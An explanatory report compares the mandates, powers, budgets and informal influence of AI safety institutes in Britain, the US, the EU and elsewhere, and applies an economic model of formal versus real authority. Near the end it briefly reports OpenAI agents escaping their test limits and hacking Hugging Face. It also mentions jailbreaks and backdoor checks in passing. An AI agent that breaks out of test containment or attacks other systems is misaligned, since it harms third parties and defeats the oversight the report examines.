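# Formal mandate and practical influence of AI safety institutes and regulators

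## What a mandate is and how influence can differ from it

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test or supervise frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each body has a mandate, the tasks and powers that a statute, executive order or ministerial decision gives it. Each also has some influence on what AI companies and governments do, but its mandate is often a poor predictor of how much influence it has.

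Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models that companies provide voluntarily, and neither can compel a company to act. Yet by mid-2026 observers rated them very differently. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article Transformer published that summer, described CAISI as a capable body that the administration had largely bypassed when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It said AISI carried more weight across its own government. Part of the evidence was that the system cards for those models, the documents in which developers report tests and safeguards, listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI.

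That is one outlet's judgement, and a gap in a system card is weak evidence because the developer decides what the card includes. But other reporting is consistent with that judgement. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Funding and publications are not the same as influence either, so the terms need to be used carefully.

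### The three bodies and their names

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the science department that had housed AISI and moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

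CAISI began in the same month as AISI, as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI in June 2025, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new version as "pro-innovation". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes President Trump's order to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". After that order, in autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In this report, "CAISI" refers to the body under all three names.

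The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) created the EU AI Office, which has kept its name, within a department of the European Commission. The decision came before the EU AI Act, which the office now helps to enforce. The office supervises general-purpose AI models and has had legal powers over the companies that make them since 2 August 2026. Araujo and colleagues were therefore right to distinguish it from the British, American and Japanese institutes, which had no such powers.

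### Mandate, authority and influence

An agency's tasks are easy to confuse with its powers. A task is something the agency is supposed to do, such as evaluating how models could be used in cyberattacks. A power is authority over others, and an agency can have many tasks without any powers.

The powers that matter most here are information powers, which are legal rights to demand documents, data or access to a model, and remedy powers, which are legal rights to order a change, stop a release or impose a fine. AISI and CAISI have neither. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the EU AI Act gives officials information powers to require a developer to hand over technical documents and open its model to evaluation. Officials can then use remedy powers to demand safeguards or, at the extreme, a withdrawal from the market.

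Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over it, whoever holds the legal right. The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable show how the two can differ. The Department of Commerce had the formal authority and officially made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people the president listens to, in which the commerce secretary seems to have been one of the less influential. CAISI, which sat inside the department, apparently had little real authority. The gap is milder in Brussels, where the Commission imposes the fines and the AI Office has the task of helping to prepare its decisions, which may give the office a good deal of real authority over them.

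Influence is a change in what a company or government does that would not have happened without the agency. By this definition, an agency can do a lot of work and have no influence. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If every developer would have released the same model with the same safeguards anyway, those evaluations had no influence on developers. A single phone call would have influence if it delayed a launch. An agency that persuaded a developer to weaken its safeguards would also have influence.

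Influence can include the use of legal powers, as when a fine changes a company's conduct. A body can therefore fall short of its mandate as well as exceed it. A right to inspect models, for example, is of little use without staff who know how to inspect them. Christoph thought the AI Office was under-resourced for the work it was about to take on. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU announced 38 more staff for the office on 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers took effect.

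### Four channels beyond the mandate

Convening means bringing companies, experts or governments together to reach an agreement the agency could not impose. Suppose an institute with no rule-making power invites six developers to a workshop, and all six agree to use the same template for reporting dangerous test results. Holding the workshop is well within an ordinary mandate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, tasked it with convening outside researchers, and CAISI convenes a taskforce of experts from across the federal government on AI and national security. The result exceeds the mandate, because nobody had the right to order a common practice. Much convening produces no such result, or none that anyone can see. The consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety grew from about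 200 members to about 280, yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

Information access gives an agency knowledge that ministers and outside experts lack. Agencies usually get it through pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its release. For example, testers might get an unreleased model to write working attack code against a water company and show the transcript to the developer, which then repairs its filter before launch. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own access to companies' development approaches as privileged. Companies give this access under voluntary agreements and may withdraw it, whereas they could not lawfully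 refuse a request made under an information power. In September 2026, according to press reports in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Access returned in October, but the British AI minister, quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, would not call it permanent.

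Access may also achieve little if the findings do not reach the people who decide. CAISI seems to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models days before the model went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer reported little sign that the evaluations affected what followed.

Informal relationships are harder to describe because little about them is written down. For example, a developer's head of safety might call an evaluator, hear that one safeguard looks weak, and delay a launch by four days. Sometimes the contact becomes informal pressure, meaning requests, warnings or hints that carry weight but are not legal orders. In a September 2026 letter, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic". The same letter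 dealt with an Anthropic model that AISI had not been allowed to test, so regular contact evidently does not guarantee access. Industry can also influence the institutes through these relationships. Araujo and colleagues reported a worry among analysts that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

The last channel is personnel. An evaluator might leave an institute to run a minister's office, for instance, and the next bill might then contain the risk thresholds she used in her tests. AISI has several such links. De Zoete used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, and Jade Leung held that post in mid-2026 while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer. In October 2026, the US administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an official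 who said CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where AI decisions were being made. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because officials may gain influence by moving closer to power while their agency loses its independence.

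### What an agency can influence

An institute's influence can depend on what it is trying to change, so asking whether it "has influence" in general is not very informative.

Safeguards are probably the easiest part of a developer's work for an institute to influence. If testers find a way round a model's filters, the developer usually wants to know, and the repair may take days. Release decisions are harder to influence, because a delay costs revenue and may let a competitor take the lead. Under AISI's founding paper, the institute would not certify any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Evidence that AISI improves safeguards is therefore not evidence that it has ever stopped or postponed a launch.

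Government policy covers laws, export controls, security guidance and what the state buys. An agency influences it by advising officials and ministers, and the companies may never hear of that advice. Transformer's case for AISI rested partly on this kind of influence, since the institute contributes to regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. CAISI can also influence what the state buys, because NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying. A decision not to buy a model is a policy decision even if no rule changes.

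An event can appear to show influence on one target when it shows influence on another. For example, GPT-5.6's release date changed because the US administration delayed the model and then approved it. If CAISI's tests had caused the delay, they would have influenced government policy, and that policy would have affected OpenAI.

### Why influence is hard to measure

An institute's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In December 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AISI's testers were taking longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The same passage mentioned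 the institute's work with companies to strengthen their safeguards. But developers also have their own reasons to stop jailbreaks, including bad publicity and the findings of their own testers, and the published figure doesn't show how much they would have improved without AISI. If they would have managed a 30-fold improvement alone, AISI accounts for the increase from 30 to 40, but if they would have reached 40 anyway, it accounts for none of the improvement.

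Influence can also go unrecorded when companies act in anticipation. A company that expects a test may fix a fault beforehand, so the testers find nothing. In the EU, duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the EU could enforce them. In the meantime, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. A researcher counting formal demands would find none for that year, because the AI Office sent its first legally based requests for information only in late August 2026 (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* give different days). Some signatories may well have changed their practices because they expected enforcement, while others may have committed only to what they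 were already doing.

Agencies have budgets to defend, and they publicise what went well. In a May 2026 announcement, CAISI credited its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but named no product. Developers also benefit from publicity, because an outside tester's name in a system card makes them look careful. Neither side has much reason to publish advice that a company ignored.

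Private advice may leave no public trace. Republican Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that by the end of June he was asking the White House to let the centre publish its findings again. Some of CAISI's work is still on NIST's pages, which carry its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. But an agency that mostly briefs officials privately will look weaker than one that publishes, even where the two have equal influence. This could explain some of the contrast between AISI and CAISI, but probably not all of it, because Transformer's account of who took part in the American decisions does not depend on what CAISI published.

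### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what an agency may do, but not whether anyone pays attention to it. Theory can identify the conditions under which a decision-maker would follow advice it is free to ignore, but it cannot establish that those conditions held in London or Washington. Statistical studies of older agencies are better at finding regularities, such as whether legally independent bodies behave differently from dependent ones, though it is unclear how well results from other fields apply to a young institute that tests AI models.

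Historical cases have a large advantage because archives and memoirs eventually reveal the advice given in private. But they over-represent dramatic episodes, because those are the ones people write about. For the institutes themselves, the most concrete evidence is the testing record. A system card or evaluation report can link a particular flaw to a particular repair, though the institute and the developer choose what to publish. Press reports fill some of the gaps. Much of what the public knows about CAISI's recent position comes from a few unnamed people (two former officials in the Associated Press's account and two sources in Transformer's). They may have their own stake in the story.

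Before-and-after comparisons are the closest available substitute for knowing what would have happened without an institute. If a developer releases one model with AISI's testing and the next without it, any difference in the safeguards may reflect the institute's influence. But there are only a handful of such pairs in 2026, and the models, the politics and the companies' own safety rules were all changing at the same time. The EU's formal requests provide a firmer record, with a legal basis and a deadline for each reply, but that record covers only about three months.

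## What the founding texts allow each body to do

AISI has no statutory basis. Its founding text is a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament without a vote and which creates no legal powers. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute's tasks were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The paper defines an evaluation as an assessment meant to improve understanding, with no pass or fail result.

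The paper was also tentative about access. Leading companies had promised the earlier taskforce priority access to their systems, but the government undertook only to "seek" the same for the institute. The government also wanted a process for companies to respond to the institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". Ministers evidently expected developers to fix the problems testers found, but they gave nobody the power to require it.

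The government promised to make the institute's work available to the world, with conditions. The institute would share test results "as appropriate", and with other countries only where it could do so safely and securely. AISI therefore has no duty to publish any particular evaluation. It has good reason to keep some results private, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot, but the same wording would also let it withhold a result that merely embarrassed a company or a minister.

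### How ministers changed AISI's remit

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The founding paper had listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the first things to evaluate. Under the new remit, the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle left those issues to other parts of the department.

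Kyle also gave the institute a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Its remit still covered the risk that models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. These changes added no powers and needed no legislation, so ministers can narrow or widen such a mandate quickly. The House of Lords learned of the changes from a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

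The prime minister's reorganisation of July 2026 moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the public sector. AISI is now closer to the prime minister than its founding paper placed it, but it still has no legal powers. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends Cabinet and belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

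### CAISI's tasks and agreements

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* traces the original institute, now CAISI, to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute lost that legal basis when President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but it continued inside NIST. Since June 2025 it has worked from a list of tasks that the commerce secretary set. Congress has not written those tasks into law, although a bill to do so is moving through the House.

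The list has hardly changed since then. The 2025 version, reproduced by SSTI, an American science and innovation policy non-profit, opens with the same tasks as the list now on NIST's website, except that the order replaced "AI" with "SI". CAISI is to be industry's main contact in the government for testing. It helps to develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

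CAISI's last task is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That wording could plausibly cover parts of the EU AI Act. This task makes CAISI partly an advocate for the companies it tests. AISI's founding paper includes no similar task.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It also recommends that CAISI study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. It makes no comparable recommendation to publish evaluations of American models. The assessment of GLM-5.2 that remains on NIST's website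 is consistent with this difference, because the model is Chinese.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their central term, under which NIST would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after public release. That wording does not define "major" or specify how many days before release the testers get the models. The research service also noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

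NIST filled part of that gap in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said they built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the Action Plan. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Staff from other agencies may take part. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" in CAISI's own list of tasks. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no requirement for companies to fix faults and no penalty for leaving.

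*Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a broader voluntary accord, which they called "morally binding". The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, commission independent external assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. In that account, no government agency has a right to see those reports.

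### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It created a separate route for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities and gave most of the authority to the security agencies. Section 3 puts three officials in charge: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

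They need only consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI can still take part, because NIST can send whomever it likes to the meetings, and CNA later described CAISI as playing a role in the testing framework. But an official could leave CAISI out without violating the order.

A model that crosses the benchmark threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order has the three officials build a process to determine that threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. The wording leaves unclear whether the determination is the choice of threshold, the decision about a given model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both,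 and objects that one official sets the standard and also decides who meets it, with no outside check. Even if it covers only one of these, the NSA director has considerable formal authority, and the order does not list NIST among those to consult at that step.

Developers can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that gives the government access only two days before its first partner is within the order's terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no criteria for choosing those partners.

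An earlier draft had 90 days rather than 30. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut because laboratories could comply without delaying a release. He added that the 30 days were calendar days and that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Neither point is in the order. The classified threshold may well limit the framework to such models in practice, but outsiders cannot check.

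The order also bars anyone from using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or a requirement to clear models before release, but section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. So the government can run a voluntary testing scheme while the Commerce Department restricts a model through export controls, as it did with Mythos and Fable. A company deciding whether to volunteer would presumably consider both.

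The order provided no new funding, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, and left the definition of a covered model for later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The framework's detailed terms may therefore be stricter or looser than the order's.

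### The EU AI Act's enforcement articles

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act's threshold for which models get the closest attention is public, unlike the American benchmark, which is secret. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

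Under Article 91, the Commission may request the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a formal request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

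Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a way to turn an informal promise into a legal duty.

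All three articles use the verb "request", but Article 101 backs the requests with fines. A developer that refuses a request for information, supplies misleading answers, denies access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

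The powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not these powers.

The Act does not require companies to get the AI Office's permission before releasing a model, and Articles 91 to 93 do not set up routine testing before release, which is the core of what AISI and CAISI do. The EU can compel far more than either institute, but the texts don't guarantee that it will see a new model before its release. The Commission's duty to publish is also limited. It must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, but Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they collect.

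### Japan, Korea and Canada

Elsewhere, the institutes mostly resemble AISI. Japan created its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government look into harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Businesses are expected to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties. The institute itself has no powers over companies.

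South Korea is the exception because its institute has a basis in statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. It also lets the minister investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct one, with fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Act may have made the institute harder to abolish, but it gives the institute itself no authority over anyone.

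It is also small. ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다* (2025) put its operating budget for 2025 at 7.2 billion won, with another 11.6 billion for developing safety technology. Its staff grew from 7 at its launch in November 2024 to 21 by the following spring.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with its US counterpart, began in November 2024 within the federal industry department. The government gave it C$50 million over five years, largely for research, but no enforcement powers. A proposed AI law that would have created a regulator lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

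### Budgets and staff

Transformer put the British AISI's funding at almost six times that of the American CAISI, while ABC News put it at about eight times. Both figures are roughly right, and they differ because of a single loan.

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the May 2026 rate of about $1.33 to the pound used in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In the US, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The AI Security Institute's funding is therefore about 8.8 times CAISI's, a little more than ABC News' figure.

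Transformer started from about $15 million. It added half of a $10 million loan, which it described as spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) confirms the award and its size. Without the loan, the ratio is 88 divided by 15, or 5.9. This higher ratio is the better guide to regular funding because the loan runs out, while the lower ratio, which includes the loan, better describes what CAISI could spend in 2026.

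Both ratios slightly overstate CAISI's resources relative to AISI's. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement accompanying the spending bill, which provided "up to" $10 million, so the figure is a maximum. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, on top of its budget.

Larger British figures usually cover several years. Mint reported that AISI got £240 million in 2025 and put its annual budget at about £66 million, while The Indian Express gave total backing of £360 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but did not say over how many years. If the money were spread over three years, AISI's annual funding would rise to about £106 million, or about 14 times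 CAISI's appropriation if that stayed the same.

Staff numbers are less certain because sources count different people. AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff, The Indian Express reported roughly 100 employees, and ZDNet Korea reported 130 at the end of 2024, including 60 researchers. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at around 40 people or fewer. In 2025, before it announced the 38 extra posts, the Commission counted more than 125 people in the whole EU AI Office, many of whom do not work on enforcement.

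| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2023 command paper and later ministerial decisions | Commerce Department direction | 2024 Commission decision and the EU AI Act |
| Information power | None; voluntary access | None; voluntary agreements | Documents, information and model access (Articles 91 and 92) |
| Remedy power | None | None | Corrective measures, restriction or recall, and fines, all decided by the Commission (Articles 93 and 101) |
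| Reporting line | Cabinet Office | NIST, then the commerce secretary | European Commission |
| Duty to publish | General promise to share work, with discretion over results | None in statute | The Commission must list systemic-risk models; no general duty to publish evaluations |
| Budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Up to $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
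| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Around 40 or fewer, inferred from Transformer | More than 125 in 2025, plus 38 posts announced in July 2026 |

### Powers on paper and promises in practice

The reporting lines in the table can quickly become misleading, because oversight can change without anyone amending a text. CAISI officially answers to NIST and the commerce secretary. But a senior Commerce official told The Information, whose report CNA relayed in October 2026, that the secretary had six months earlier invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. ABC News then reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

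A regulator may also leave a legal power unused. Korea's science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines under the AI Basic Act, so a company reading only the statute would overestimate its immediate risk of a fine. In Europe, the AI Office has begun to send requests for information, but no one can tell from the text of Article 93 whether the Commission would order a popular model off the market.

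Voluntary arrangements are harder still to judge from their wording. AISI's founding paper gave it no right to object when the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute in September 2026. ABC News found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' promises under that month's accord. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Britain's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister, Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The answer depends on what the companies had actually done.

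## Theories of how an agency without legal powers can shape decisions

AISI and CAISI can only advise, so developers, ministers and presidents can ignore their findings. Economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why decision-makers might follow such advice anyway. They disagree about whether the advice would still influence decisions if governments ruled out ever backing it with law.

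### Aghion and Tirole's model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled a "principal", who has formal authority over a decision, and an "agent", who investigates and makes a recommendation. Their examples include a board of directors and its managers, and a thesis adviser and a student. In AI testing, the principal could be a developer and the agent an institute that evaluates the developer's model.

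The principal can carry out at most one project, such as repairing a filter, setting a new limit on use or delaying a launch. At first neither side can tell the projects apart, and at least one is so bad that an uninformed principal would rather do nothing than choose at random.

Both sides then investigate, and each learns either exactly what every project is worth or nothing at all. The principal learns the values with probability E and the agent with probability e. Each side chooses how hard to look, and each further increase in its probability takes more effort than the last. The agent recommends the project that suits the agent best after learning the values, and otherwise admits to having learned nothing and recommends inaction.

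The principal can always overrule the agent, and does so when she is informed and prefers a different option. When she is uninformed, she accepts the agent's recommendation because she could otherwise only guess or do nothing. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. If the principal is informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, the agent effectively decides in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

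What each side gains depends on how far they want the same thing. The principal's favourite project earns her B, and the agent's favourite earns the agent b. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets βb. Both α and β are above 0 and no higher than 1, and a higher number means closer interests. With g_P(E) and g_A(e) as the costs of investigating, the payoffs are:

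Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The first term in each line covers cases where the principal knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers cases where she relies on the agent.

Suppose a developer's staff learn what they need to know in 20% of cases (E = 0.2) and an institute does so in 70% (e = 0.7). The developer decides 20% of cases, and the institute effectively decides 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. In the other 24%, neither knows enough and nothing changes. If the institute then loses early access to models, as AISI reportedly did in September 2026, its mandate stays the same but e might fall to 0.3. The institute would then decide only 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and nothing would change in 56%.

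The developer loses too. If its favourite project is worth £10 million and α is 0.5, its average gain per decision falls from £4.8 million to £3.2 million, before the cost of investigating. It now has a reason to investigate more, because the marginal benefit of raising E, which is (1 − αe)B, rises from £6.5 million to £8.5 million. If the marginal cost rises in proportion to E, the developer will raise E from 0.2 to about 0.26, and the institute's share will fall slightly further, to 22%.

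A developer can also reduce an institute's real authority by being good at testing. With E at 0.8 and e back at 0.7, the institute decides only 14% of cases, even with full access. It also has less reason to investigate, because its marginal benefit from doing so, (1 − E)b, falls as E rises.

### Why a repair is easier to get than a delay

Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal's and agent's interests are at least somewhat aligned (α > 0). In their basic model, an uninformed principal therefore always accepts an informed agent's proposal, since doing nothing earns her nothing. They mention in a footnote that α might be very negative in some cases. A principal who expected that would refuse, however well informed the agent was. The formula (1 − E)e therefore applies only to proposals that the principal expects to be better than inaction.

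A developer whose outside testers have found a way round a filter might think there is a 10% chance that the flaw will lead to an incident costing the company £50 million. Removing the risk would then be worth £5 million to it. With the same finding and equally credible testers, the developer would readily pay £200,000 for a repair, but would accept a three-week delay costing £20 million in sales only if it put the chance of an incident above 40%.

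The institute may well want the delay, because it also counts harm to people outside the company. If the incident would cost society £500 million in total, preventing a 10% chance of it is worth £50 million, and three weeks of lost sales look small by comparison.

An agency's influence also depends on the kind of evidence it offers. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the other side can check without effort, from "soft" information, which it can only treat as a suggestion. A transcript of a successful attack is fairly hard, because the developer can run the attack again. A judgement that a model needs another month of study is much softer. If some of the agent's possible projects would lose the principal money, the principal can demand hard information that rules those out before agreeing to any project. An institute can often provide such information when it proposes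 a repair, but it will struggle to do so when it proposes a delay.

If the model is right, an institute should easily get flaws fixed but rarely get a release postponed. A single postponement would not refute the model, since a finding can alarm the developer enough that it also wants to wait. A series of delays would be evidence against it if developers expected to lose money on them and nobody but the institute was pressing for them.

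How often a developer rejects an institute's advice is a poor measure of the institute's influence. Aghion and Tirole point out that agents censor themselves when they know that a proposal will fail. For example, an institute that never asks for a delay because it expects to be refused will have no rejected requests on record. They suggest other measures, including questionnaires, checking afterwards who benefited from the decisions, and finding out whom people in an organisation try to win over.

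### Ministers as principals

Some conditions are better for an institute when the principal is a minister rather than a developer. Ministers presumably care more than a company does about harm to the public, which raises α. They are also busy, and in the model a principal who supervises many agents learns less about each one's work and approves more of what they propose. Urgency has a similar effect, because a principal who would lose a lot by waiting investigates only briefly. A minister with forty other programmes and two days to decide will probably rely heavily on whoever has tested the AI model.

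CAISI's experience in 2026 fits this poorly, if Transformer was right that CAISI's tests hardly affected the decisions on Anthropic's models. Under this theoretical model, decision-makers may have believed they already knew enough, or expected CAISI's preferred course to serve them badly. But the president may also never have received CAISI's findings, or may have received them alongside advice from more trusted people. The basic model leaves out both possibilities because it has only one agent, whose report always reaches the principal.

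Having several principals also affects an agent's influence, as it may have done for CAISI once White House officials began helping to manage it. Aghion and Tirole thought that principals with conflicting aims may block more proposals and investigate more for themselves, but that an agent can sometimes play them off against each other.

The model also bears on what a developer will tell the government. Here the developer is the agent, because it knows its own AI system best, and a government body is the principal. If the government has the right to decide, the developer gains from sharing early information only when β is greater than e. A developer that understands its system well (e = 0.9) and expects to dislike most of what officials would choose (β = 0.4) does better by keeping quiet. If the developer keeps the right to decide, it never loses by sharing, because the officials' knowledge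 affects the outcome only when the developer is ignorant. Aghion and Tirole doubted that this result would hold in every extension of the model.

AISI's founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator. This statement may have a practical use, because companies may show more to a body that has no legal power to act on what it sees. But AISI also advises ministers, who can propose laws. A developer that expects its disclosures to lead to legislation has the same reason to withhold information as one that deals with a regulator.

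### The threat of law

A developer may also cooperate because it fears legislation. Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that a government will step in if voluntary efforts fail. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied industry self-regulation in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves.

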